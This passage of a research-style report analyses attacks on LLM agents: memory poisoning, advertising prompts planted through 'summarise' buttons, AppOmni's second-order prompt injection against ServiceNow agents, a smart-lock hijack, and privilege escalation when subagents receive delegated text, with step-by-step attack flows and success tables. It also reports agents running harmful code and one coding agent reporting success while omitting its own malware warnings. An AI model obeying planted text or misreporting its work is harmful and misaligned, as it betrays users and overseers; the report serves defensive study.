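Summarising can help by dropping the planted text. Mem0, which extracts separate facts from each session, saved untuned planted text in only 61% of runs, compared with about 98% or more for the other four systems. Tuning the text raised Mem0's figure to 77%. *MemPoison* (2026) describes an attack designed to survive this kind of selective saving, with success rates of up to 95%. A company therefore shouldn't rely on extraction to filter out planted text.

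### Attempts to plant recommendations

Microsoft (2026) found companies trying to poison assistants' memories for advertising. Its security researchers reviewed AI-related links in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 different prompts of this kind from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries. A typical link sat behind a button that offered to summarise a page with AI. Clicking the button opened the user's assistant with a prompt already filled in, containing instructions to summarise the page and to remember the company as a trusted source.

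All the companies were real businesses, and one sold security products. Several probably didn't write the prompts from scratch, since Microsoft traced the practice to free tools that generate such buttons and are advertised as a way to get a better position in AI answers. Microsoft also points out that many of the sites have comment sections, and an assistant that has learned to treat a site as reliable may treat strangers' comments there the same way.

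Microsoft's figures cover attempts, not how many people clicked, how many assistants saved the entry, or whether any later recommendation changed. Microsoft notes that results varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour reported earlier. The study is good evidence that ordinary companies want to do this and have the tools, but weak evidence about harm.

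The text also arrives by an unusual route, the user's own input box, so the harness labels it as a user message even though the user never wrote it and may not have read it.

### A user who honestly saves a false fact

A simple mistake can have all the effects of context poisoning. Suppose a clerk misreads an email and tells the records agent to remember that the florist has moved to Mill Lane, when it hasn't. The entry persists and misleads the agent a month later. If the clerks share a memory, it also misleads colleagues who know nothing about the email.

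The false entry still isn't poisoning, because nobody placed it to mislead. The clerk was authorized to save facts about customers and used that authority as intended. If a stranger had phoned the clerk and lied about the move, she would have saved the same entry just as honestly, but the stranger would have poisoned the memory through her. Whether an entry counts as poisoning therefore depends on who caused the false content to enter the store and why, which can't be determined from the entry alone.

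Advertising is harder to classify. A user who tells an assistant to prefer a certain supplier has stated a preference, even if the supplier is a bad one. But if a summary button secretly sends the assistant the same instruction, that is poisoning, because the user agreed only to a summary.

The clerk's mistake gives the company a reason not to rely only on remedies that look for attackers, because a filter that trusts staff will accept her entry. A way to find and correct false entries helps with both attacks and honest mistakes.

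### Source labels and review before writing

The most useful label records each entry's source and stays with the entry through every summary and merge. The harness should attach the label, because a model that has misread the source will also mislabel the entry. When software combines a customer's claim with a manager's note, the result should carry the customer's label as well as the manager's. Labels still fail when the harness has the wrong source, as with Microsoft's buttons.

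AM-Sentry, the defence that Torres and colleagues propose, uses source information to decide what to save. In the middle one of its three settings, a language model rates each candidate entry from 0 to 1 for usefulness ($u$), reliability ($r$), how far it resembles an instruction ($t$), and how identifiable its origin is ($o$). Ordinary software then calculates

$$U = 0.6u + 0.4r, \qquad V = t(1-o)$$

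and saves the entry only if $U > 0.4$ and $V < 0.6$. By the published scoring guide, an instruction in an untrusted email has $t = 1$ and $o = 0.2$. Its $V$ is 0.8, so the software rejects it.

But the guide gives contact information a $t$ of only 0.1, so a colleague's false new address in the same email has a $V$ of 0.08. If the model considers the address essential, $U$ is at least 0.6 and the software saves it. This setting could let through the attack that Torres and colleagues use as their main illustration. The equation treats danger as a matter of instructions, so it gives a low score to a false address, which does harm when it is taken as fact.

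At the strictest setting, AM-Sentry assesses whether an entry could do harm by changing the agent's behaviour, and rejects it on that ground alone if the risk is too high. A second model then checks for signs that the text deceived the first. AM-Sentry can screen entries again when the agent recalls them, dropping directives from untrusted sources and claims that contradict trusted ones. Torres and colleagues report that the defence makes the attack much less successful and keeps the agents useful. For something as consequential as a new address, though, checking the company directory would be more reliable than using another model to judge the entry.

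Dong and colleagues show that such reviews depend heavily on what the reviewer is told to look for. They had GPT-4o inspect the attacker's questions before the agent handled them. When the prompt described the trick of moving one patient's data to another, GPT-4o caught 131 of 135 attack questions about patient numbers, but none of the 135 aimed at the shopping agent. With a general prompt to flag anything risky, it caught 53 of the 135 shopping attacks, but it also flagged 34 of 50 harmless questions in the patient test.

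People can review entries too. Microsoft's Copilot lets users see and delete saved memories, and a help desk could have a clerk approve each new case note. Review is practical when an agent saves a few notes a day, but less so for the several systems above that save something after every session. The reviewer also needs the original text and its source, since the false policy on identity checks looks normal on its own.

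### Separate stores, expiry and rollback

Giving each user a separate store would stop MINJA in its basic form, because the attacker's records would affect only the attacker. Dong and colleagues point out that an attacker could take over another user's account, but stealing an account is a much harder and more familiar crime than typing questions, so separate stores would still be worth having. They would not stop the email attack, in which the outsider's text enters the victim's own store through the victim's inbox. They would also make the help desk's case notes less useful, because the notes' value depends on everyone sharing them.

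Expiry limits how long a planted entry can do harm but can't prevent it, because an attacker can plant the entry just before the victim asks, as Dong and colleagues point out. Deleting everything by age could even help the attacker, since honest records about the same subject protected the health-records agent in the test by Sunil and colleagues. A better rule would let unconfirmed claims from outsiders expire soon and keep confirmed facts longer. Sunil and colleagues tried a related defence that gives entries trust scores which decline with age. They found the threshold hard to set, because a strict one rejected every entry and a loose one missed subtle attacks.

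Rollback returns the memory store to a state from before the poisoning. Torres and colleagues did this between scenarios by reloading a clean copy of each agent's memory. They knew exactly when the planted entry had arrived, but a company that discovers a false entry months later usually won't know when it was added. Restoring an old copy also discards every legitimate entry added since that copy was made.

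Deleting only the false entry may not be enough either, because an agent that acts on it can save the result as a new entry. In Yang and colleagues' runs with tuned text, 37% to 63% of the recalls that contained poison, depending on the memory system, included at least one entry that a later session had created or altered. To trace and remove what came from the false entry, the company needs a record of which entries the agent had recalled when it wrote each new one. Even a complete clean-up of the store does not undo the agent's past actions, such as sending invoices to the wrong address.

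## Attackers who use another user's or agent's permissions

Shared tickets and memory let one person's text reach an agent that works for someone else. If the agent follows instructions in that text, it acts with permissions the writer doesn't have. Security engineers call such an agent a confused deputy, meaning a program that uses its own or its user's legitimate authority on behalf of someone who lacks it.

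The term comes from a 1988 paper by Norm Hardy, so the problem is much older than language models. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Android phones, in which an app without permission to read the phone's location gets the location through the settings app, which has that permission. The paper distinguishes this case, where the settings app is honest, from collusion, where two apps combine their permissions on purpose. For instance, one app can read the user's Gmail credentials and passes them to another that has internet access.

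### Three identities behind one action

When an agent acts, up to three identities are involved:

- the **writer** of the text that led to the action
- the **user** who started the task
- the **account** under which the agent runs

A user who gives an agent a task may not know what text the agent will read while doing it, whereas someone who types a command into an ordinary program has usually written that command themselves.

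An agent can act through the user's own account or a separate one. ServiceNow, a platform that many companies use for help desks and internal requests, offers both. ServiceNow's *Implement access control in Now Assist AI agents* calls the first option, which is the default, a "dynamic user" because the agent takes on the identity of whoever invoked it. The second, an "AI user", has fixed roles (bundles of permissions), so the agent can complete tasks that the person invoking it could not.

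An AI user is sometimes necessary, but it makes the agent a deputy by design, so the company must carefully control who may invoke the agent and what it will do for them. In a chain of agents, ServiceNow checks each component against the account of the one just before it. If the first agent runs as an AI user with broad roles, the check on the next agent uses those roles rather than those of the person who started the task.

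### How a ticket author's reach grows

Let $P_w$ be the set of actions that a writer $w$ has permission to take, and let $N$ be the set of agents that the writer's text can bring into the task. Agent $i$ has tools that can perform the actions in $T_i$, and it runs under an account $r(i)$ with permissions $P_{r(i)}$. In the worst case, where every agent complies and no human has to approve anything, the writer can bring about

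$$\mathrm{Reach}(w) = P_w \cup \bigcup_{i \in N} \big(T_i \cap P_{r(i)}\big)$$

The intersection is needed because an agent can take an action only if it has both the tool and permission to use it. The danger comes from the union, because each agent that joins the task adds its own actions to what the writer can do.

At the bookkeeping company's help desk, the triage agent can pass tasks to the other three agents, so $N$ contains all four. A stranger can initially only submit a web form, but in the worst case could use that ticket to change any customer's record with the clerk's permissions, send email from the support mailbox, and run commands on the live servers with the on-call engineer's permissions. Probably no single employee can do all of this.

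### The ServiceNow case

In November 2025, the software security company AppOmni published an attack on Now Assist, ServiceNow's set of AI features. Aaron Costello, who led AppOmni's security research at the time, found that a user with almost no permissions could get an administrator's agents to copy confidential records. He called this a second-order prompt injection, in which planted text is stored and takes effect when an agent acting for another user, usually one with more privileges, reads it.

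The attack relies on a feature called agent discovery, which lets Now Assist agents call on each other even if nobody has put them in the same workflow. One hidden component manages the task and hands out parts of it. When it needs an agent, a second component, the Orchestrator, searches for the most suitable one. Discovery needs three conditions, and all of them held by default:

1. The language model supports discovery. Both models that customers could select as the default did.
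2. The agents are on the same team. ServiceNow automatically grouped agents that a company deployed to the same chat assistant.
3. Each agent is discoverable. Publishing an agent made it so.

According to Costello, most users and even administrators don't know that the components behind discovery exist.

For his main test, he deployed two of ServiceNow's ready-made agents where only an administrator could use them. One reads incident tickets and summarises them. The other can read, create and update tickets and related records. The attack then went as follows:

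1. A low-privileged user, who could create tickets but not read other people's, submitted a ticket. Its description contained an instruction to copy the text of a confidential ticket into this one, with the help of other agents if necessary.
2. The administrator had the first agent process the new ticket.
3. The agent followed the planted instruction, and discovery brought in the record-management agent.
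4. Using the administrator's permissions, the agents read the confidential ticket and wrote its contents into the attacker's ticket.
5. The low-privileged user opened that ticket and read the copied text.

ServiceNow's access rules worked as intended throughout the test. They stopped the low-privileged user from opening the confidential ticket, and they let the administrator's agents open it because the administrator had access to it. ServiceNow's built-in protection against prompt injection was also on the whole time.

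The attacker needed a way to receive the information. If the first agent had only read the confidential ticket, its summary would have gone to the administrator, but the record-management agent could write the text somewhere the attacker was allowed to look. Together, the two agents had the same effect as a pair of colluding apps, though neither was malicious.

Costello's other tests used more complex text and different tools. The table shows how the ticket author's reach grows with each kind of agent on the team.

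| Agents that the ticket can reach | What its author can bring about, at worst |
|---|---|
| None | Create tickets and read their own |
| Summarising agent | Also mislead the administrator with a false summary |
| Record-management agent as well | Also read and change other people's tickets |
| An agent that sends email as well | Also send the contents of records outside the company |
| An agent that assigns roles as well | Also become an administrator |

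Unlike the earlier steps, the last step enlarges $P_w$ itself. Once the attacker's own account has the administrator role, the attacker no longer needs the agents, and switching them off won't undo the damage.

This is good evidence that the route existed, but AppOmni reports neither the number of attempts nor the success rate. The AI Agent Index, a public catalogue of deployed agents, lists the finding as risk research, not as an incident.

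AppOmni also has a commercial interest. Its post advertises AgentGuard, a product that watches agents for suspicious behaviour, and SecurityBrief covered the product together with the research. Costello told The Hacker News that companies that don't examine their configurations closely are "likely already at risk". That may be true, but AppOmni did not say how many companies have the vulnerable settings.

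### ServiceNow's reply and the settings that help

ServiceNow told Costello that the behaviour was intended, and it updated its documentation to explain the risk. It also emailed its customers about the risk, according to AdExchanger's *How Agentic AI Can Break In The Real World*. As of early 2026, discovery remained on by default. Costello thinks customers should have to opt in.

ServiceNow had responded very differently to another flaw, which Costello reported in October 2025. The flaw let someone without a login impersonate a user and do anything that user could do, according to The Hacker News' *ServiceNow Patches Critical AI Platform Flaw Allowing Unauthenticated User Impersonation* (2026). It had a severity score of 9.3 out of 10, and ServiceNow patched most of its hosted systems on 30 October.

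In both attacks, the attacker acts with another person's permissions. The impersonation flaw made the software misidentify who was making the request, an error that programmers can correct. In the discovery attack, the software correctly identified the administrator as the person who started the task, so ServiceNow had some grounds for saying that the system worked as designed. But ServiceNow also chose the defaults, and an administrator can hardly accept the risk of a feature without knowing that it's on.

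Costello recommends four measures:

- **Supervised mode.** A person approves each action by a tool that can change records or send email.
- **No override.** One system property makes all of an agent's tools run without approval if any one of them does. It is off by default and should stay off.
- **Separate teams.** Each team contains only the agents needed for one kind of task.
- **Monitoring.** The company compares the tools an agent used with the task it started from.

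AppOmni sells a product for the fourth measure, but the first three are settings in ServiceNow. Supervised mode is probably the strongest of them, since Costello says his attacks worked only when tools ran without approval. In that mode, an administrator who had asked for a summary would have seen a request to rewrite the ticket, which ought to look odd. Costello concedes that supervised mode reduces automation.

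Splitting agents into separate teams would keep those that assign roles or send email away from strangers' tickets. This might not have stopped the main demonstration, because a team that handles tickets may well need to both read and update them.

### What has changed since

Victor Chen, a ServiceNow employee, describes new controls added in two releases. One made administrators specify who can discover and use each agent and which account it runs under. The other, in December 2025, added role masking, which is also a required setting.

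Without role masking, an agent that runs as a dynamic user gets all of that user's roles. With it, the agent gets only the roles that are also on an approved list, as ServiceNow's *Role masking for AI agents* explains. If $K_i$ is the set of actions that agent $i$'s approved roles permit, its contribution to the attacker's reach shrinks from $T_i \cap P_u$ to roughly

$$T_i \cap P_u \cap K_i$$

where $u$ is the user who started the task. If none of the agents on a team has a role on its list that can create administrators, a planted ticket can't use them to create one, even when an administrator starts the task. This is a real improvement. The copied ticket is harder to prevent, because a record-management agent needs a role that lets it read and update tickets. An approved list that includes this role would still permit what the agents did in Costello's test.

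According to ServiceNow's *Role masking in Now Assist AI agents*, the platform applies these limits first to the workflow, then to the agent and then to the tool. With role masking, each stage can remove roles but not add any. That would have helped if the summarising agent's narrow limits had also applied to the record-management agent. But the Orchestrator picks agents from a team, so the two may be at the same stage, each with its own limits.

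Role masking also doesn't cover agents that run as AI users. For other agents, ServiceNow's *Enable Role Masking for Agents* lists the masking setting's default as on and its fallback as off, and advises administrators to make sure the setting exists. Apparently, masking is off if the setting is missing, and ServiceNow names privilege escalation as a risk in that case.

TechTarget's *ServiceNow reintroduces itself as an AI 'security company'* describes another control, which ServiceNow demonstrated in April 2026 and planned to release in August. In the demonstration, it alerted an administrator to a prompt injection, displayed the systems the agent could affect, and disabled the agent and its tools. This control can limit the damage from a detected attack, but the protection in Costello's test did not stop the attack even though it was switched on.

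### The search agent and the smart lock

In January 2026, Ji and colleagues showed a similar attack between two agents in a home. They used AIOS-AutoGen, a framework in which agents run like apps and broadcast messages to each other. In their scenario, a user whose agent controls the front door lock installs a web browser app from an outside source, and the app comes with its own search agent.

The search agent has a search tool but no access to the lock. Its developer has put an instruction in its system message, which the user can't see. Whenever the user searches for something, the search agent first broadcasts a request to unlock the front door. The lock agent receives the request and unlocks the door.

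Ji and colleagues also carried out the attack without a hostile developer, by planting an instruction in web content that got an honest search agent to send the same request. They report that their attacks also worked on standard AutoGen and on AIOS-MetaGPT, where agents send messages directly to one another instead of broadcasting them. They found no large benchmark for this kind of attack, so they used case studies and give no success rates. Three related frameworks are too few to support their claim that the problem is "pervasive" in systems with several agents.

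The lock agent had good reason to accept requests from other agents, since cooperation is the purpose of such a system. What it lacked was a way to tell whether the householder wanted the door open. (Their proposed defence, a form of mandatory access control, blocked the attack by tracing the request back to an unverified agent.)

### Which definition covers both cases?

Most people would call both the ServiceNow agents and the lock agent confused deputies. But Siu and colleagues define the term too narrowly for either. In their example, an employee asks an agent for everyone's salaries. The employee has no access to the personnel database, but the agent does, and it answers. The formal condition is

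$$(s_{\mathrm{user}}, s_{\mathrm{target}}) \notin R \quad \text{and} \quad (s_{\mathrm{agent}}, s_{\mathrm{target}}) \in R$$

where $R$ is the set of permitted pairs and $s_{\mathrm{user}}$ is the signed-in user who started the task. At ServiceNow, that user was the administrator, who did have permission to read the confidential ticket. Only the writer of the planted text lacked it, and the condition doesn't mention the writer.

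Their framework still covers the ServiceNow attack in other ways. The attack breaks data isolation because it sends information to a person who has no right to it. It also meets their two conditions for an indirect prompt injection, though the wording of the condition about sources causes a problem. Siu and colleagues count users as authenticated if they are currently signed in. Under a literal reading, the attack would not be an injection if the attacker stayed signed in while the administrator's agent ran. They presumably mean signed in as the user of the current task.

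Two other definitions are instead too narrow. In *Delegation Without Trust*, Dantuluri and Sundi (2026) say that injected content manipulates an agent into using its authority for the attacker's goal. This fits the ServiceNow case but leaves out the employee who asks for the salaries. Ji and colleagues count any action beyond the minimum needed for the user's request as privilege escalation. Read literally, this also excludes the employee's case, because looking up the salaries is what the employee requested.

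A definition that covers both cases has to refer to whoever supplied the instruction, whether that was the user or the writer of a ticket. Call this source $w$. An agent that takes an action $a$ under an account $r$ is a confused deputy if

$$a \notin P_w, \qquad a \in P_r, \qquad a \notin A_w$$

Here $A_w$ is the set of actions that someone with the necessary authority has agreed to let $w$'s requests trigger. The source does not have permission to take the action, the agent's account does, and nobody with the necessary authority has agreed to let the source's requests trigger it.

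The third condition keeps useful work from being classed as a confused deputy problem. Neither the bakery owner nor the clerk could have cleared the disk on the live server, so the operations agent would count as a confused deputy under the condition from Siu and colleagues. But the company set up its help desk so that customers' reports could lead to repairs, and clearing the temporary disk was one of those repairs.

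| Case | Siu and colleagues | Dantuluri and Sundi | Ji and colleagues | Definition with $A_w$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employee asks for all salaries | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| ServiceNow ticket | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Planted web text opens the lock | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Bakery owner's report leads to a repair | Yes | No | No | No |

This definition inherits a problem from the framework by Siu and colleagues, because someone still has to work out which text served as the instruction. The company also has to decide what belongs in $A_w$. This is easy for some tasks. For example, the help desk can decide that a customer's ticket may change the billing address only on that customer's own account. A complete list would be much harder to write for server repairs.

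### Credentials that narrow with each delegation

Many agent systems pass one broad credential from agent to agent, which lets an attacker reach more than they otherwise could. Dantuluri and Sundi, whose gap analysis appeared at the end of August 2026, built a small system of this kind. The main agent received a single bearer token, which works for anyone who holds it, and passed it unchanged to its subagents and tools. The model decided whether an action was allowed.

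The researchers tested four threats: a confused deputy, a stolen token, planted text that leads an agent to exceed its task's permissions, and a compromised subagent. All four attacks succeeded, which was almost inevitable because the researchers had left out every protection they went on to recommend. It is more useful to ask whether real frameworks also lack those protections.

Dantuluri and Sundi listed eight requirements. A system should trace each permission back to a human, ensure that delegation can only narrow it, tie tokens to the program that received them, expire tokens quickly, replace keys regularly, revoke permissions promptly, keep a complete log, and make permission decisions outside the model. They ran a scenario in LangGraph, inspected the code of CrewAI and AutoGen, and read the MCP specification. The three frameworks met none of the requirements by default. They acknowledge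 that none of the three is presented as an authorization system, and that a company can add its own controls.

MCP did better because its tokens are short-lived and each is valid for only one server. But the specification has no rule for narrowing permissions when one agent delegates to another. The ratings of MCP are somewhat unreliable, since two of the paper's tables disagree about key replacement, revocation and logging.

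Real MCP servers may also fall short of the specification. Zhou and colleagues surveyed 7,973 servers on the internet and found that over 40% offered tools without any authentication, according to Dantuluri and Sundi.

The remedy is an on-behalf-of credential, a token that records who is acting for whom. An existing standard, OAuth Token Exchange, provides for such tokens. At the help desk, the bakery owner's change of address could work like this:

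1. The clerk signs in and receives a token that permits changes to customer records.
2. The triage agent asks a broker, an ordinary program, to exchange this token for a narrower one. The new token records that the records agent is acting for the clerk at the triage agent's request. It permits one change to the bakery's billing address and expires after five minutes.
3. The records agent submits the token with its tool call, and the broker checks it before the database makes the change.

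If $S_0$ is the set of actions that the clerk's token permits and $S_k$ the set after $k$ delegations, then

$$S_0 \supseteq S_1 \supseteq S_2 \supseteq \cdots$$

Such tokens would stop the salary request, because the agent could no longer use permissions that its user lacked. A token bound to one program is useless to a thief who can't also pose as that program. The log would show that the records agent made the change for the clerk, which a shared login would have hidden.

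Dantuluri and Sundi built a broker in about 160 lines of Python and report that it blocked all four threats. In 2,000 simulated scenarios, a compromised subagent with a bearer token could take any of 8,100 actions, compared with an average of 1.5 with the broker. That average mostly reflects how small the simulated tasks were, as the researchers partly recognise. They put more weight on their finding that the number of actions available to the subagent with the broker didn't depend on the size of the system, which is a sound reason to use narrow tokens.

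The broker also rejected all 200,000 forged tokens. The forgeries were random or altered versions of real tokens, so any system with properly signed tokens should do about as well. Each check took about 2.6 microseconds, so speed is no reason to skip it. The experiments did not include a live model. Both researchers work for VotalAI, which sells a product based on the same principles.

### Misuse inside the granted scope

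On-behalf-of credentials alone would not have stopped the ServiceNow attack, because the agents were already acting at the administrator's request and with the administrator's permissions. A token would have recorded this correctly but omitted the ticket's author, because the author only supplied text and did not delegate any authority. The token records who delegated authority, but the agent may be following someone else's instructions.

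If the platform had issued a token for the administrator's request that permitted only reading the new ticket, the agent could not have read the confidential one. The platform could have issued this token before any agent read the attacker's text, because summarising a ticket always needs the same permissions.

Other tasks are less predictable. The clerk asks the triage agent to get each new ticket resolved, and the agent can't determine what that requires until it reads the ticket. If the model then sets the scope of the next token, the attacker's text can influence that scope. Suppose a stranger's ticket asks for a new billing address on the florist's account. The triage agent could request a token for exactly that change. The broker would issue the token because it is much narrower than the clerk's own permissions, and the billing address would be changed.

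Dantuluri and Sundi's broker checks whether an action lies within the delegated authority, so it can block only misuse that goes outside it. If planted text leads the agent to attempt something the token permits, the action passes the check. Their claim to block the confused deputy, which they describe as an agent that has the authority but uses it in an unintended way, therefore needs a qualification. Their stated goal, that a hijacked agent can't exceed what someone explicitly delegated to it, is more modest and more accurate.

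An attacker may need to change only one detail of a permitted action. Ji and colleagues demonstrated this against CaMeL, which fixes the sequence of tool calls before the agent reads any outside text. A homeowner asked the agent to give his daughter access to the front door and said that her ID was in a recent message. The agent correctly planned to read the message and then grant access. But an attacker had added text to the message that replaced her ID with his own, so the agent used the homeowner's permission to give the attacker access to the house.

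The help desk can protect the florist's address by having the ticket system put the account number from sign-in into the token. The model then can't change the number, so a ticket from the stranger's account can alter only the stranger's own record. The homeowner can't do the same, because the agent could find his daughter's ID only in the message. He would have to confirm the ID himself or store it beforehand somewhere other people can't edit.

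## Text that gains authority when one agent passes it to another

Planted text can gain authority when one agent passes it to another, even if both agents have the same permissions. The first agent may receive the text in a tool result, which its model should treat as information, and then pass it to the second in a user message, which that agent's model should normally obey. This differs from a confused deputy, which lets an attacker use permissions the attacker lacks, as the administrator's agents did at ServiceNow.

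He et al. use the term "instruction privilege escalation" for text gaining authority when one agent passes it to another. In one example from their August 2026 study, Codex was running on GPT-5.5 in a project folder that an attacker controlled. The folder contained an instruction to start a server program that would let outsiders run commands on the machine. Codex had full permission to run programs, but it inspected this one, saw what it did and refused to start it. In another run, Codex passed the instruction to a subagent running on the same model, and the subagent started the server.

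### When the level rises

The definition uses the three instruction levels from the first section:

$$\text{tool} < \text{user} < \text{system-effective}$$

Each piece of content $c$ has an origin level $P(c)$, the level at which it first enters the agent. The origin level never changes. But the harness may carry the content into later contexts, and each time it does so, it presents the content at some level. If $P_{\mathrm{har}}^{(k)}(c)$ is the level after $k$ such steps, escalation has occurred when

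$$P_{\mathrm{har}}^{(k)}(c) > P(c)$$

Suppose a stranger's ticket at the help desk claims that the florist's account is a duplicate and asks for its deletion.

1. The triage agent reads the ticket through a tool, so the request has the origin level "tool".
2. The triage agent writes a task for the records agent, which is to delete the florist's duplicate account.
3. The harness starts the records agent and puts the task in its context as a user message.

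The stranger's request gains the clerk's permissions when it reaches the records agent, and it gains the user label because another agent passed it on. If the records agent had read the ticket itself, the request would still have gained those permissions, but it would have stayed at the tool level.

This also differs from attacks that imitate the markers around a user message to try to make the model misread them. The records agent's model reads the markers correctly, because the harness did put the text in a user message.

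The definition of escalation does not include harm. The bakery owner's request for a new billing address also counts, because it rose from tool to user in the same way. He et al. accept this and treat execution and damage as separate matters. In their terms, escalation is a normal part of delegation that an attacker can exploit.

The definition excludes some dangerous cases. If the clerk pastes a stranger's ticket into a request, the text first enters at the user level and never rises. If Kimi loads a stranger's text from an AGENTS.md file at startup, that text has a system-effective origin, so it doesn't rise either. The text does rise if an agent first reads it with a file tool and then copies it into AGENTS.md.

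Paraphrase is harder to handle because the formula treats $c$ as the same content before and after the hand-over, but the triage agent usually writes its own sentence. He and colleagues assign no level to a model's own output, and their definition doesn't specify how much an agent can reword a request before it becomes new content. A defender should probably keep the request at its original level, however it is reworded.

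### Goals, schedules and installed subagents

Any feature that saves text from one context and loads it into another can raise its level. He and colleagues describe several besides delegation:

| Feature | When the harness loads the saved text | Level of the text then |
|---|---|---|
| Stored goal | Each time the agent stops before it has reached the goal | User |
| Scheduled task | At a set time, once or repeatedly | User |
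| Installed subagent | Whenever an agent calls that subagent | System-effective |
| Skill (saved instructions for one kind of task) | A short description at startup, the full text on use | System-effective for the description, user for the full text |

An agent can often create such an entry with an ordinary tool call. If the triage agent scheduled a weekly task because of an instruction in a ticket, the harness would deliver the task as a user message every week, even after everyone had forgotten the ticket. An installed subagent is worse, because its saved instructions take priority over requests from every user whose work it handles.

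### The test on six coding harnesses

He and colleagues had agents set up and start a small to-do application from a project folder that contained the attacker's text and code. The researchers tried to cause 13 harmful outcomes, such as stealing a secret key, deleting a database, stopping a security monitor and giving the attacker remote access. They made up to ten attempts at each outcome. The harmful code was in plain text, so an agent that read it could see what it did.

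The comparison covered three known kinds of injection that left the text at the tool level: one presented the harmful step as a requirement, one imitated the model's own reasoning, and one imitated a user message. None of them achieved any objective on Claude Code, Codex or Kimi. The best of the three achieved seven objectives on Gemini CLI, the weakest harness.

With delegation, the attack achieved all 13 objectives on all six harnesses. The table also shows the success rate per attempt and the results of a test with installed subagents. In that test, the harmful instructions were in plain view at the system-effective level.

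| Harness and model | Objectives, best ordinary injection | Success per attempt, delegation | Objectives, harmful text visible at system-effective level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 4.8 | 0 | 31.7% | 0 |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 0 | 100% | 7 |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 7 | 61.7% | 8 |
| Qwen Code, Qwen3.7 Max | 1 | 61.7% | 11 |
| Kimi, Kimi 3 | 0 | 64.9% | 7 |
| OpenCode, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1 | 72.5% | 13 |

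An attack can succeed on all 13 objectives and still fail often on individual attempts. If it works 31.7% of the time, it has about a 98% chance of working at least once in ten attempts. The researchers also seem to have stopped at the first success for each objective. If so, Codex's 100% rests on only 13 attempts, and the true rate could be as low as 75%.

Most failed attempts ended before the text gained any authority. The averages for Claude Code work out to about 41 attempts, and the task reached a subagent in only 13 of them. The attack succeeded all 13 times, so the user was protected only when the main agent did not pass the task on.

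Attacks through scheduled tasks on Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code, and through stored goals on Codex, also achieved all 13 objectives, so the problem is unlikely to be specific to subagents.

### The label or the missing context?

He and colleagues conclude that the higher level changed the models' decisions. But the subagent also differed from the main agent in starting without the conversation in which the main agent had inspected the program. Anthropic lists this intentional separation among the benefits of subagents because it keeps exploratory work out of the main conversation. In the server example, the separation also meant that the subagent never received the main agent's discovery.

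The subagent said it would run the program directly, apparently without reading it. It may have obeyed a request it knew to be dangerous because the request was labelled as coming from the user, or it may not have recognised the danger. In a similarly ambiguous case, a Claude Code subagent ran a script that deleted a database, then warned about the deletion and asked whether the user had intended it. He et al. interpret this as obedience despite recognised harm, but the subagent may have recognised the harm only after running the script.

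A change of context can alter a model's response even if the label stays the same. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) argues that no message is an instruction or data in itself. In its example, an email returned by a tool is only information in one conversation but amounts to a directive to share project details in another, even though its words and level are the same in both.

To separate the two explanations, an experiment would need to vary them independently:

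| | With the main agent's findings | Without the main agent's findings |
|---|---|---|
| **Request in a tool result** | A | B |
| **Request in a user message** | C | D |

The study compared conditions similar to A and D. If the label explains the change, the attack should usually fail in A and B and succeed in C and D. If the missing findings explain it, the attack should usually fail in A and C and succeed in B and D. If both contribute, the success rates in B and C would fall between those in A and D.

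All four conditions would need the same model and the same wording of the harmful request. In the study, the wording differed between the ordinary injections and the delegated tasks, which may explain part of the gap. A and B would also need a user message, since an agent can't start without a task. That message must not tell the model to follow the tool result, because that would give the tool result the user's authority.

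Some existing evidence supports the label. Three harnesses use automatic permission review, in which a second model approves or blocks risky actions. The attack again achieved all 13 objectives on these harnesses, in some cases because the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly treated the delegated request as the user's approval.

He and colleagues also tested installed subagents. They first got the harmful subagent installed, which worked in 46.2% to 100% of trials, depending on the harness. Even when its instructions openly described the harmful step, the attack achieved seven objectives in Codex, compared with none at the tool level, and all 13 in OpenCode. The model had the relevant information, so a lack of it can't explain these successes.

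With Claude Code, the attack achieved none of its objectives. But when the researchers moved the harmful code to a separate file, it achieved all of them with every harness, including Claude Code. What the model could see therefore seems to matter most for Claude Code, while on OpenCode the text's high level was enough. These tests also used different texts, all at a higher level than a delegated task, so they can't replace the missing experiment.

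### Do agents trust other agents too much?

Two studies from 2025 attribute the problem to agents trusting whatever other agents tell them, which is a broader cause than the user label. *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov, 2025) examines systems in which an orchestrator, or coordinating agent, assigns work to agents that browse the web, read files and run code. In the attack, the user asks for the contents of a web page that contains text posing as an error report. The browsing agent passes this text on, and the orchestrator tries to fix the supposed error by having another agent run the attacker's code.

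They tested three frameworks, AutoGen, Crew AI and MetaGPT, with GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Flash. Crew AI ran only with the OpenAI models. Each variant of the attack had ten runs. An attempt succeeded if the system tried to run a program that would give the attacker a command line on the user's machine. The web attack succeeded in 45% to 64% of runs on average, depending on the framework and the type of orchestrator, while older injection texts succeeded in 0% to 1%. (Most of these averages don't match the results for individual models. Plain means of the models' rates would run from about 49% to 77%.)

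If the harness returns the false report to the orchestrator as a tool result, the report keeps its original authority level. But it gains credibility because it now looks like a fellow agent's account of a technical problem. Its authority level may rise later, when the orchestrator turns it into a task for the agent that runs code.

Triedman and colleagues also had the user ask directly for the harmful program. GPT-4o refused 72% of these requests and never carried one out, but it ran the program in 58% to 90% of the web attacks. The disguised requests often worked even though they lacked the genuine user label that the direct requests had, which counts against the label as a full explanation of why the attacks succeed.

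Some runs point to lost information as a cause. In several Crew AI runs, the coding agent recognised that the code was malicious and wrote warnings into it, but reported success to the orchestrator without mentioning them. The orchestrator told the coding agent to run the code, and it did. A correct origin label on the code might have helped, but so would a report that included the warnings.

In *The Dark Side of LLMs*, Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025) tested whether they could get 18 models (versions dated November 2024 to July 2025) to install a program that gives an attacker control of the computer. The request came from the user, from a document that the agent retrieved, or from another agent that had read such a document. They tried six versions of the request, running each up to three times, and counted a model as vulnerable if any run succeeded.

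By that measure, 94.4% of the models were vulnerable to the user's request, 83.3% to the document and 100% to the other agent. Lupinacci and colleagues conclude that models treat fellow agents as inherently trustworthy. Their detailed results support a weaker claim:

| Source of the request | Vulnerable models | Combinations of model and request with a success |
|---|---|---|
| User | 17 of 18 | About 74% |
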